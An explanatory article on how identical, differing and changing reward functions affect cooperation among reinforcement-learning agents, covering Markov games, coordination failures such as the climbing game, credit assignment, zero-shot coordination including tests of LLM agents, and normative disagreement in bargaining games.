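# How different and changing reward functions affect cooperation among agents

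## What does it mean for agents to have identical, different or changing rewards?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. After the agents act, each receives a number from the environment, called its reward. A learning algorithm adjusts each agent to increase its rewards over time. An agent's *reward function* is the rule that determines its reward from the situation and all the agents' actions. A designer can give all agents the same reward function or different ones.

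If every robot in a warehouse fleet earns a point for each parcel the fleet delivers, no robot gains by getting in another's way. If each robot earns points only for the parcels it carries itself, a robot may gain by blocking an aisle. Rewards can also change while the robots learn, for example because customers begin to pay more for fast deliveries. Game theorists and psychologists studied how such arrangements affect cooperation long before anyone trained software agents, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

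### The Markov game

The standard model is the Markov game, also known as a stochastic game. Lloyd Shapley defined it in 1953, and Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, credit him with the first general dynamic model of a game. As Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning*, set it out, a Markov game with n agents has these parts:

- a set of states S, where a state s describes the whole situation at one moment;
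- a set of actions for each agent, whose simultaneous choices form the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the joint action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function Rᵢ(s, a) for each agent i;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. Agents are usually assumed to be selfish, so each seeks the policy that maximizes its expected return, where the return is Rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γRᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²Rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + …. Because Rᵢ depends on the joint action, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

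Agents have *identical rewards* if Rᵢ(s, a) = Rⱼ(s, a) for every pair of agents, every state and every joint action. Game theorists also call this common interest or common payoffs. Agents with identical rewards have no conflicts of interest, but they can still fail to coordinate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) treats this miscoordination as a separate failure from conflict between agents with different goals.

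Rewards are *heterogeneous* if at least two agents value the same outcome differently. Hu, Pu and colleagues (2025) call this objective heterogeneity in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and they require unequal rewards for only one state and joint action. Because this definition is so easy to meet, they also measure how much rewards differ. They compare two agents' reward functions at each state and joint action and average the gaps, giving more weight to situations that are more likely to arise.

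They leave differences in the discount factor out of their scheme because they treat them as a matter of algorithm design. Such differences can still create conflict between agents. For example, suppose two agents can each choose between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 3 five steps later. The agent with γ = 0.9 values the later reward at about 1.77 today and waits, while the agent with γ = 0.7 values it at about 0.50 and does not. A clean comparison of reward functions therefore holds γ equal across agents.

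Rewards are *time-varying* if an agent's reward for the same state and joint action changes between rounds, episodes or stages of training. This depends on what the designer includes in the state. For example, if the price of apples changes daily and the state includes the price, one fixed reward function covers every day. If the state omits the price, the reward for the same apple might be 1 on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, for no reason the agent can observe.

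### Symmetric rewards are not identical rewards

Two agents can run the same reward code and still have different reward functions. Suppose two agents reach for a prize that only one of them can have, and a programmer gives both the line "1 if I hold the prize, otherwise 0". "I" refers to a different agent in each copy, so the rewards are (1, 0) if agent 1 gets the prize and (0, 1) if agent 2 does. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that two men who desire the same thing, and cannot both enjoy it, "become enemies". The programmer could make the rewards identical by changing the line in both agents to "1 if anyone holds the prize, otherwise 0".

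Game theory calls a game between such agents *symmetric*, which *Securing Equal Share* (2024) defines to mean that all players have the same actions and that reshuffling who plays which action reshuffles the payoffs in the same way. The players' payoffs can still differ. Symmetry is easy to confuse with equal payoffs, even in formal work. *Structural Relations of Symmetry among Players in Strategic Games* (2017) examines a definition of symmetry that fits intuition well for two players, and proves that with three or more it requires all players to receive the same payoff.

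Identical rewards also do not guarantee that a game is symmetric. A pilot and a navigator may both score 1 for a safe landing and 0 for a crash, but the outcome depends heavily on which of them flies.

### Four ways for rewards to differ

The mildest difference between rewards is one of scale. If agent 2's reward is always ten times agent 1's, both agents rank all policies in the same order, so their interests don't conflict. Hu and colleagues still define these agents as heterogeneous, and their measure would put some distance between the two, so a large distance does not prove conflict. Scale matters when the rewards are added together, because agent 2's reward then dominates the total.

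Agents may also differ in how much weight they give to others' rewards. The *environment reward* is what an agent receives from the environment, and the *effective reward* is what it maximises once its preferences about others are included. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) takes this distinction from interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology that holds that people act on an "effective matrix" of payoffs rather than the "given matrix" of the game. The paper expresses the weight as an angle, the agent's *social value orientation*, which is 0° for a selfish agent, 45° for a prosocial one and 90° for an altruist.

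The formula for social value orientation compares a target angle θ* with the angle θ that the agent observes, where θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward). The effective reward is r − w·|θ* − θ|, where r is the agent's environment reward and w sets how much the difference between the angles matters. Even an agent with a target of 90° keeps the term r, so it still gains something from its own reward and is less altruistic than an agent that cares only about the other's payoff. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) also lists a competitive orientation, in which the agent tries to widen the gap between its own outcome and everyone else's.

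Agents that prefer different outcomes differ by more than the scale of their rewards, but they can still share an interest in cooperating. Suppose two robots must meet at bay A or bay B. Meeting at A gives the first robot a reward of 2 and the second a reward of 1, meeting at B reverses these rewards, and both get nothing if they miss each other. Both want to meet, but they disagree about where. This pattern often arises when each agent has its own costs. *Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Teams with PALO Bounds* (2018) builds each agent's reward from a global part, which all agents share, and a local cost that depends on the agent's own action. All the agents then want the job done, but each may prefer that another take the high-cost actions.

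At the extreme, agents have opposed rewards, so one agent's gain is another's loss. With two agents, this means R₂ = −R₁. Even agents of the same kind can be opposed. *Pure Saddle Points and Symmetric Relative Payoff Games* (2010) shows that if each player's payoff in a symmetric two-player game is replaced by its lead over the other player, the result is always a symmetric zero-sum game, where the payoffs add up to zero. A designer who rewards two agents for beating each other therefore puts them in total conflict, whatever the original task was.

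Most situations worth studying are *mixed-motive games*, in which the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. One kind is the *social dilemma*, in which each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

### Three ways for rewards to change

Some changes in reward come from outside the agents. For example, a delivery may earn less than it did last month because fuel costs more, demand has shifted, or a customer has lost interest. The agents didn't cause the change and can't stop it, and they may learn of it only when their rewards fall.

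Agents can also change one another's rewards. Du and colleagues survey several mechanisms for this. Some let an agent give away part of its reward or pay another agent an incentive. In others, one agent proposes a contract that sets rewards according to the state and both agents' actions. If the other agent agrees, the contract binds them both for the next step. A later version adds side payments, so that an agent could, for example, pay a neighbour to clean the river while it picks apples. Agents may also buy and sell stakes in each other's future rewards.

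The remaining kind is a schedule that a designer fixes in advance. Training might begin by rewarding each robot for its own deliveries and move step by step to rewarding it for the fleet's total. The reward would be (1 − λ) × own + λ × total, with λ rising from 0 to 1. If the robots cannot observe λ, the schedule may affect their learning algorithms in the same way as a drift from outside. The difference is that the designer can choose the schedule for its effect.

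Two other processes look like changing rewards but leave the reward functions unchanged. The first is a change in the state of the environment. In one of the games that McKee and colleagues use, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick, and a patch of trees that they strip bare never recovers. Their total reward then collapses, though each apple they pick still earns 1. The second is learning. As Du and colleagues explain, whenever one agent improves its policy, the others experience a change in their environment. An action that used to earn a high reward can stop doing so because a neighbour now responds to it differently.

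### Different rewards and different policies

Agents can behave differently even when they have the same rewards. Hu and colleagues distinguish objective heterogeneity, or differences in reward functions, from policy heterogeneity, in which two agents have different observations or actions available, or choose differently after the same observation.

In an example from *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022), a team of robots shares one reward. The team earns 1 if every robot plays action a, slightly more than 1 if exactly one plays b and the rest play c, and 0 otherwise. The team earns the most when one robot acts differently from the others, even though they all receive the same reward. Getting agents that are alike to take different roles is called *symmetry breaking*. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) studies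 more generally which team rewards call for specialists and which can be maximised just as well by agents that all behave the same way.

It works in the other direction too. Two drivers with different destinations have different rewards, and both stop at red lights.

### The Provide/Take game

A small invented game illustrates these distinctions with numbers. Two agents simultaneously choose Provide or Take. Providing reduces the provider's reward by 1. It increases the other agent's reward by 3, but only if the other agent Takes. Providing is like cooking dinner for someone who has to come to the table to eat it. If both agents cook, both have spent the effort and neither eats.

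The table shows how three kinds of pair value each joint action. Each cell gives agent 1's reward and then agent 2's.

| Agent 1 / Agent 2 | Selfish agents (own payoff) | Altruists (the other's payoff) | Agents that receive the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provide / Take | −1, 3 | 3, −1 | 2, 2 |
| Take / Provide | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Take / Take | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Provide / Provide | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |

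The environment's payoffs are the same in every column, and only the agents' effective rewards change. Selfish agents' effective rewards equal their own payoffs. Altruists who maximise the other agent's payoff have the same pair of numbers as selfish agents, but in reverse order.

All three columns are symmetric, but only the sum gives the two agents identical rewards. Two altruists are the same type of agent, yet they value Provide/Take at 3 and −1, a gap as large as the selfish pair's. Each would prefer to be the one who provides.

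One formula covers all three columns: (1 − α) × own payoff + α × the other's payoff. Selfish agents have α = 0 and altruists have α = 1. At α = ½, each agent receives half the sum of the two payoffs, which differs from the last column only in scale.

### What counts as better cooperation

When a team has identical rewards, the shared reward is the obvious measure of success. When rewards differ, someone has to choose a measure. Du and colleagues find "little consensus" on how to measure cooperativeness, and describe many existing measures, such as the amount of waste that agents clear from a river, as subjective or tied to one task.

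Whether agents maximise their total reward or their own is easy to miss when it is part of the problem definition. Hu and colleagues let reward functions differ, but define the best joint policy as the one that maximises the sum of all agents' rewards. In McKee and colleagues' work, each agent maximises its own effective reward. The same set of differing reward functions could lead to smooth cooperation under the first objective and conflict under the second.

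Du and colleagues find that all the mixed-motive work they discuss measures *collective return*, the group's total environment reward. This total doesn't show how the reward is divided among the agents. Over ten rounds of the Provide/Take game, an agent that always provides to a partner that always takes ends with −10, while the partner ends with 30. If the two take turns providing, each ends with 10. The collective return is 20 in both cases. McKee and colleagues ran into this problem when populations made up entirely of altruists earned a large collective return that went mostly to a few members.

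*Equality* scores measure how evenly returns are divided among agents, which the total does not show. The usual score is 1 − G, where G is the Gini coefficient: the sum of |Uᵢ − Uⱼ| over all ordered pairs of agents, divided by 2n² times the average return. Alternation scores 1 and the fixed roles score 0, as one would hope. But two agents that both Provide for ten rounds, and lose 10 each, also score 1. If both always Take, the average is zero and the score is undefined. Equality is not very informative without the total, and the formula was plainly not designed for groups whose returns can be negative.

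McKee and colleagues use *median return*, the environment reward of the group's middle member, because it responds to both the size and the distribution of rewards. Suppose five agents earn 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0, while another five earn 15 each. Collective return is higher for the first group (100 against 75), but median return is higher for the second (15 against 0). The median can still miss large losses, since it would stay at 15 if two agents in the second group dropped to nothing. With only two agents, the median is the same as the average.

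One can also measure how well each agent does by its own effective reward. This accounts for the agents' preferences and can reverse which agent appears better off. When an altruist always provides to another altruist, the provider's environment return over ten rounds is −10, but its effective return is 30. The provider got what it wanted, while the partner collected all the benefits but had its own preferences unmet. Effective rewards are awkward to add across agents, however, because multiplying one agent's reward function by ten can greatly change the total without changing that agent's behaviour.

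Changing rewards complicate every measure of cooperation that counts payoffs. If the benefit of a provided good falls from 3 to 2 while two agents keep alternating, their collective return over ten rounds drops from 20 to 10, even though they cooperate just as well as before. It is fairer to compare the group's earnings as a share of the most it could have earned under the rewards at the time, which is 100 per cent in both periods.

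## Do identical rewards make a group act as one decision-maker?

A group of agents with identical rewards acts as one decision-maker if a single controller sees everything the agents see and chooses all their actions. When the agents choose separately, the group may not act as one, even though its members agree about which outcomes are best.

Craig Boutilier described the favourable case in 1996 as a multi-agent Markov decision process. This is a Markov game in which all agents share one reward function R and observe the whole state. A controller can treat the joint action a as one large action and solve

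V(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

where V(s) is the best expected return from state s and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This is the standard equation for a single agent's decision problem. Its solution gives a joint action for each state, and each agent carries out its own part. The main cost is size, since ten robots with five moves each have 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, joint actions.

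When all agents have the same reward, the best joint policy is always a Nash equilibrium. No agent can gain by changing only its own policy, because that would raise everyone's return above the maximum. But a group can also be in an equilibrium that earns much less than the best joint policy.

In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied groups whose members want the same thing but know different things and make different decisions. If the members all knew everything and could agree on one plan, they could decide as one person would. Most of the difficulties below arise because one of those two conditions is missing.

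### Several equally good plans

When each agent's reward in the Provide/Take game from the previous section is the sum of the payoffs, both agents get 2 if exactly one provides, 0 if both take, and −2 if both provide. A single decision-maker controlling both agents would choose one to provide and get 2.

Now suppose the two agents run the same policy and choose independently, each providing with probability p. Exactly one provides with probability 2p(1 − p), and both provide with probability p². The expected reward is therefore

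2 × 2p(1 − p) − 2 × p² = 4p − 6p².

The expected reward is highest when each agent provides with probability p = 1/3, where it equals 2/3. On average, one agent provides and the other takes in four rounds out of nine, both take in another four, and both provide in one. The agents lose two thirds of the available reward even though their interests don't conflict.

Neither agent can improve on this alone, because providing and taking both earn 2/3 on average against a partner that provides a third of the time. But if one agent raises its probability of providing by d and the other lowers its own by d, the expected reward rises to 2/3 + 6d². Learning can therefore widen a small accidental difference between the agents until one always provides and the other always takes.

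The loss can be far greater in larger teams. *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with an even number n of agents, each choosing 0 or 1. The team earns 1 if the first half all choose 0 and the second half all choose 1, or vice versa, and nothing otherwise. If all the agents independently choose 0 with the same probability θ, the expected reward is 2θⁿᐟ²(1 − θ)ⁿᐟ². The best value of θ is ½, which makes all 2ⁿ joint actions equally likely. Only two of them earn the reward, so the team gets on average 2/2ⁿ of what it could have earned, which is half for two agents and about 0.2 per cent for ten.

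The example is extreme because it matters which agents choose 0. If any even split earned the reward, ten agents with the same policy would succeed about 25 per cent of the time. The problem is still relevant because designers often train one policy and copy it to every agent, which lets all of them learn from the same experience. If each agent observes its own identity number, a single policy can assign different roles. But Zhong and colleagues point out that agents with different abilities can still interfere with one another's learning when they share a policy.

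Even with separate policies, agents with identical rewards may fail to act as one decision-maker, because they may all adapt at once. Suppose both agents in Provide/Take currently provide less than a third of the time. Each one's best reply is to provide, but if both switch to Provide together, they get −2, the worst result in the game. Each one's best reply is then to take, and when both switch again, they get 0. If they keep replying in this way, they will never end up in different roles.

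Zhong and colleagues avoid this by updating the agents one at a time in a random order, each accounting for the changes already made. They prove that, if every agent observes the full state, the exact form of the method never lowers the team's return and leads towards Nash equilibria. A practical version took 8 to 9 per cent longer to run than a shared-policy method on two simulated robot tasks, and generally earned higher returns.

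In small games, random variation in learning is often enough for agents with identical rewards to coordinate. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied two agents that each earned 10 when their actions matched and 0 otherwise. Each agent kept a running estimate of what its own actions earned and increasingly chose the action with the higher estimate. The agents soon coordinated, settling on one matching pair in about half of the trials and on the other pair in the rest.

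### Safe plans that earn less

Agents can also coordinate on the wrong plan. In Claus and Boutilier's *climbing game*, agents A and B each have three actions, and both receive the number in the cell they choose together. These are the payoffs, as *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) reproduces them, with the rows reordered:

| Agent A / Agent B | b₀ | b₁ | b₂ |
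|---|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| a₁ | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| a₂ | 0 | 6 | 5 |

A controller would try all nine joint actions and choose the one that earns 11. Two separate learners usually proceed differently. At first, both explore at random. With a partner acting at random, a₀ earns about −6.3 on average, a₁ about −7.7 and a₂ about 3.7, so A comes to prefer a₂. B comes to prefer b₂ for the same reason, and they begin to earn 5.

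B then discovers that b₁ earns 6 against a₂, and switches. Once A has seen B play b₁ often enough, it finds that a₁ earns 7, and switches too. They stop there because both would have to switch in the same round to reach 11, and an agent that switches alone lowers the team's reward by 37 points. If A expects B to choose either b₀ or b₁, it should play a₀ only if it is more than about 77 per cent sure that B will choose b₀.

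Claus and Boutilier also tested agents with more information about the game. These agents learned the value of each joint action and tracked how often their partner chose each of its own actions. They could discover that a reward of 11 was available, but they still chose the best response to their partner's usual behaviour. Under standard conditions on learning and exploration, both kinds of learner almost surely settle on an equilibrium, but not necessarily the best one.

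One remedy is to make each agent optimistic, so that it values an action by what it would earn if its partner responded well. Early failures then don't make it abandon a₀. Claus and Boutilier tried this in a related game with two outcomes worth 10, a penalty for mismatched choices and a safe outcome worth 2. Purely optimistic agents did badly because they could aim for different 10s. In preliminary experiments, agents that also considered how likely their partner was to match them reached 10 every time.

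*Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) added optimism to a modern learning algorithm. Its agents reached the 11-point outcome in the climbing game, while the same algorithm without optimism settled on a worse one. Over 25 rounds, the 11-point outcome yields 275 points, compared with 175 for the 7-point equilibrium. Researchers still use the game to test new algorithms, as in *QSIM* (2026). Optimism is riskier when rewards are partly random, because an agent that remembers its best results may mistake a lucky action for a good one.

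### Private information

In the games so far, both agents are equally well informed about the state. Suppose instead that two robots must meet at whichever of two loading bays is free. Each bay is equally likely to be free, and only the first robot can see which one is. Both robots earn 1 if they meet there and 0 otherwise. Without communication, the second robot has to guess, so each robot's expected reward is at most ½. If the first robot can send a single message, the expected reward can rise to 1. Marschak and Radner's theory compares ways of sharing information by how much they add to the team's expected payoff, so this message is worth sending if the penalty for sending it is less than ½.

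The general model is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP). All agents receive the same reward, but each has its own observations and must choose its actions based on its own history. A good policy for one agent therefore depends on what the others may have seen and how they will respond to it.

The number of possible policies grows very fast with the number of steps. Suppose two agents each have two actions and each receives one of two observations after every step but the last. Over three steps, each agent needs an action for each of 7 possible histories, which gives 128 policies per agent and 16,384 pairs of policies. Over five steps, each agent has 31 possible histories, and there are about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs.

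Clever algorithms can skip many of these plans, but none can find the best one in polynomial time in every case. Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2002 that finding the best joint plan over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete, even for two agents. This puts it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. But if a controller sees the full state, the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of states and joint actions.

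This is a worst-case result, and many practical tasks are easier. Zhong and colleagues, who cite it, assume full observation in their proofs but report good performance on tasks where agents see only part of the state. A designer can also train the agents centrally with access to everyone's observations, then let them act separately. Central training helps the agents prepare for what their teammates might know, but when an agent acts, it still lacks its teammates' current observations.

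### Working out who earned the reward

A shared reward also makes it hard for an agent to learn which of its own actions were useful, a problem called *credit assignment*. Suppose one robot has learned to deliver parcels while another is still trying things out and often blocks the aisle. The team's reward falls when the second robot explores, so that robot may learn to stand still, even though it has no wish to leave the work to the other. Peter Sunehag and colleagues described this "lazy agent" problem in 2017.

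More teammates make an agent's own contribution harder to detect. Suppose each agent's action independently adds 1 or 0 to the team's total, with equal probability. With one teammate, that teammate's action makes the total vary with a standard deviation of 0.5, half the effect of the agent's own choice. With 100 teammates, the standard deviation is 5, five times that effect, so the agent needs roughly 100 times as many trials to measure its contribution equally well. Multiplying the reward by a constant doesn't help, because it enlarges the variation as much as the effect.

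*Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) analyses teams in which each member receives the average of the team's individual rewards. It measures how much an agent's action changes the distribution of later returns, compared with the distribution expected from the state alone. If every action leads to nearly the same distribution, the agent has little to learn from. In the paper's model, where agents start by acting at random, the average reward approaches a constant as the team grows, and the information it carries approaches zero.

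Sharing rewards does have a benefit in their analysis. Some useful actions, such as cleaning a river so that apples can grow, earn the agent nothing. If a teammate picks an apple at the same time, the cleaner gets part of the reward and may learn that cleaning is worthwhile. A larger team makes this more likely. There should therefore be a team size large enough to reward such work but small enough for agents to tell what they contributed.

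Radke and colleagues tested this in several environments. In the simplest, agents move between four locations. One location switches on a reward, another lets an agent collect it, and the other two are useless. A single agent earned 25.2 per cent of the best possible reward, while a team of two earned 66.5 per cent, which is good given that about a third of moves were random. In larger teams, agents visited the switch too often and learned similar values for all their actions.

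In Cleanup, a game with a river to clean and apples to pick, the team reward was highest with two or four agents, when half cleaned and half picked apples. With six agents, three cleaned, but two of them worked on the same stretch of river. In Neural MMO, where agents had to gather both food and water, a single agent earned nothing, teams of two to four did best, and larger teams got in one another's way.

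These results do not show that small teams produce more in total, because the team reward is an average. Six agents sharing one orchard might each get fewer apples even if they worked together perfectly. The duplicated cleaning is better evidence of a learning failure, since the third cleaner could have picked apples instead. The members might learn more from individual rewards, but their rewards would no longer be identical.

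### Partners trained apart

A team can overcome all these problems during training and still fail when one of its members meets a new partner. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues illustrated this with a lever game in their 2020 paper on *Other-Play*, a training method. Two players each choose one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Agents that train together can settle on any of the nine and earn 1 every time. If each then meets a partner from another training run, and all nine levers are equally likely conventions, they match one time in nine and earn about 0.11 on average. Two strangers would do much better by choosing the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

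This challenge, in which separately trained agents must cooperate without practice or prior communication, is called *zero-shot coordination*. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) credits the Other-Play paper with introducing the concept. Other-Play randomly relabels the interchangeable parts of the game for an agent's training partners. An agent that relied on "the third lever" would keep choosing a different lever from its partner, so the agent learns to choose the lever that remains distinct under any relabelling. The designers of both agents must agree to use the method, but they don't have to agree on how to play any particular game.

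Agents that train only with copies of themselves have little reason to learn other conventions. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) explain in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that an opponent in a competitive game keeps exposing an agent's weaknesses, but once cooperating agents have found a plan that works, neither gains by trying another. Training with varied partners helps, but Jha and colleagues found that the resulting agents failed when the task's layout changed slightly.

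Another approach is to vary the environment during training. In one test, two agents on a grid had to enter different goal squares. Agents trained with copies of themselves on many random layouts scored 0.931 with new partners on a layout they had never seen, where an ideal agent would have scored 0.955. Agents trained with copies of themselves on that same layout coordinated poorly with new partners. Changing the layout seems to teach agents to respond to what their partner does rather than rely on habits such as "red goes up". *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also varies the environment, by blocking certain states, and reports better coordination with unfamiliar partners, including people.

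Agents built on large language models usually get a written description of the task instead of training on it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on a game called Cat & Dog. One player, Alice, sees an animal, and the other, Bob, has to say whether it is a cat or a dog. Both get 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light as a signal with no penalty, or remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal, with a penalty of 5. Either player can also stop the game for a small reward.

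Alice and Bob can earn 10 if they have agreed on what the light means. Without an agreement, they can guarantee themselves 5 by removing the wall. If Bob is going to guess from the light, Alice should rely on it only if she is more than 75 per cent sure that he will interpret it correctly. Pairs of different models scored well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro treated "light on" as the natural signal for a cat, while GPT-5.2 treated it as the natural one for a dog.

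Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made the results worse. As Alice, GPT-5.2 had removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time, but after being told this it did so only about 5 per cent of the time. Otherwise it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. More capable models did not reliably do better either. The small model Qwen3-14B found the safe strategy that the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking missed, and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

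Hayler and colleagues then gave all the models the same written principles for coordinating with an unknown partner. The models consistently chose the safe option and earned 5 points. The principles were general, so they did not include a meaning for the light. Any pair that had agreed on one in advance could have earned another 5.

### What can be fixed without changing the rewards

Communication is especially useful when rewards are identical, because no agent has a reason to lie. If A announces that it will play a₀ in the climbing game, it wants B to believe it, and it wants to keep its word if B does. One such message leads to the reward of 11. A message would also settle who provides in Provide/Take and what the light means in Cat & Dog.

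Agents can also coordinate through a convention, without sending a message. In Provide/Take, the rule "the agent with the lower number provides" is enough if both agents know the rule and their numbers. Conventions are easy to establish within one organisation but harder across developers, who would have to agree on them before their agents meet. Without an agreed convention, training on varied environments can make agents more adaptable, and general principles can steer them towards options that are safe with an unfamiliar agent.

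Better learning methods can address lazy agents and poor equilibria. For example, a central training system can estimate each agent's contribution without changing the team's reward. As Radke and colleagues note, this requires a separate training phase and access to the agents' learning algorithms, which is realistic for one company's robots but not for a mixed population.

Private information is the hardest obstacle to remove. If agents could share all their observations instantly and without losing reward, the group would face the same problem as a single controller. When messages are slow or limited, or sending them reduces the reward, training cannot give an agent a fact that only its teammate has observed. The best separate policies may then earn less than a single controller would, even though all agents have the same reward. If their rewards differ, agents may also send dishonest messages,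 and someone must decide how to weigh the rewards before a controller has a single objective to maximise.

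## When do different rewards make cooperation harder?

Different rewards make cooperation harder when one agent gains from something that makes another worse off. Agents can value outcomes differently without this conflict. For example, two robots may earn different amounts for different goods, but both do better if the aisles stay clear. A conflict may be over whether to cooperate at all or over which kind of cooperation to choose.

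### The temptation to defect

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard social dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The table compares agents that maximise their own rewards with agents that maximise the average of both agents' rewards.

| Agent 1 / Agent 2 | Own rewards | Average of the two rewards |
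|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / Cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Cooperate / Defect | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Defect / Cooperate | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Defect / Defect | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

An agent that maximises its own reward should defect whatever its partner does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Game theorists call such an action *dominant*. Both agents therefore defect and earn 1 each, although both would have earned 3 by cooperating.

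With the average reward, cooperation is dominant. It earns 3 instead of 2.5 against a cooperator, and 2.5 instead of 1 against a defector.

Cooperation can be dominant even when the agents' rewards differ. Suppose each agent in the Provide/Take game gives the other's payoff a weight of α and its own a weight of 1 − α. Defection is dominant when α is below 0.2, and cooperation is dominant when α is above 0.4. In between, each agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner. At α = 0.45, neither agent has a reason to defect, even though their rewards still differ when only one defects (2.75 for the defector and 2.25 for the cooperator).

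The temptation to defect has two parts, which *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) calls greed and fear. Greed is the gain from defecting against a cooperator, here 5 − 3 = 2. Fear is the loss avoided by defecting against a defector, here 1 − 0 = 1. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, Chicken has only greed, and the Stag Hunt has only fear.

Averaging the rewards always removes the conflict, but the agents may still settle on a worse outcome, as in the climbing game. If the payoffs were 5, 4, 3 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two agents that each receive the average reward could get stuck defecting, with 3 each, because if only one switched to cooperating, both would get 2.5.

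Repeated play can also make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. With the original payoffs, a defector gains 2 once and then loses 2 in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good if the discount factor γ is ½ or more. But this kind of threat only works if both agents agree about what counts as defecting. What counts is obvious in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but not in every game.

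### Disagreement about which cooperative outcome to choose

The robots that wanted to meet but preferred different bays were playing a version of the Battle of the Sexes, also called Bach or Stravinsky. In the usual version, two people get 3 and 2 if both go to a Bach concert, 2 and 3 if both go to a Stravinsky concert, and nothing if they go to different concerts. They can choose a concert fairly by tossing a coin that both can see, which gives each an expected reward of 2.5.

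Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study a version that is harder to settle:

| Player 1 / Player 2 | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the higher total reward, 5 rather than 4. Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player, who gets 2 instead of 1. A coin toss between the two gives expected rewards of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product, the quantity that John Nash's solution to bargaining problems maximises. All three principles are impartial, because swapping the players' names would not change how they rank the outcomes. Impartiality does rule out some outcomes. For example, no impartial principle would rank rewards of (1, 11) above (15, 10).

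Stastny and colleagues call it *normative disagreement* when separately trained agents follow different principles of this kind. Cooperation can then fail even if neither agent is selfish. Suppose player 1 follows the egalitarian principle and chooses Stravinsky, while player 2 maximises the total and chooses Bach. Each chooses the concert that is better for the other, and both get nothing.

To test how much this matters, Stastny and colleagues trained agents in two social dilemmas and two bargaining games. The dilemmas were a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which an agent earns 1 for any coin it takes but loses 2 when the other agent takes a coin of the first agent's colour. The bargaining games were a repeated version of the concert game above and a new coin game. In the new game, agents can collect some coins only together, which benefits one agent more than the other,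 and can collect other coins alone. Always taking the shared coins gives the highest total reward, but a principle that penalises inequality lets the agent that gains less take some coins for itself.

They used two learning methods designed to produce cooperation. In the first, each agent accounts for how its behaviour will affect what the other learns. The second is a form of tit-for-tat in which an agent follows a cooperative policy based on a chosen principle and switches to punishment when it detects defection.

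In the social dilemmas, agents trained separately usually cooperated when they met. In the bargaining games, agents did slightly worse with new partners that followed the same principle, and much worse with partners that followed a different one.

Stastny and colleagues also tried a more flexible agent, which accepts several principles. If its partner seems to be following a different principle, the agent picks again at random from those it accepts, and it punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. The table shows scores for the tit-for-tat agents in the new coin game. A score of 1 means the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two principles, and 0 means cooperation failed completely.

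| First agent / Second agent | Highest total | Penalise inequality | Accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Penalise inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One mismatched pair scored only 0.12, while the same two principles with the roles reversed scored 0.92. A likely explanation is that different principles did serious harm only when they led the agents to make incompatible demands, as in the first pair. There, if the agent that gains less takes a coin for itself, a partner that maximises the total may treat this as defection and punish it. With the roles reversed, the better-off agent would let its partner take such coins, but the partner never tries to.

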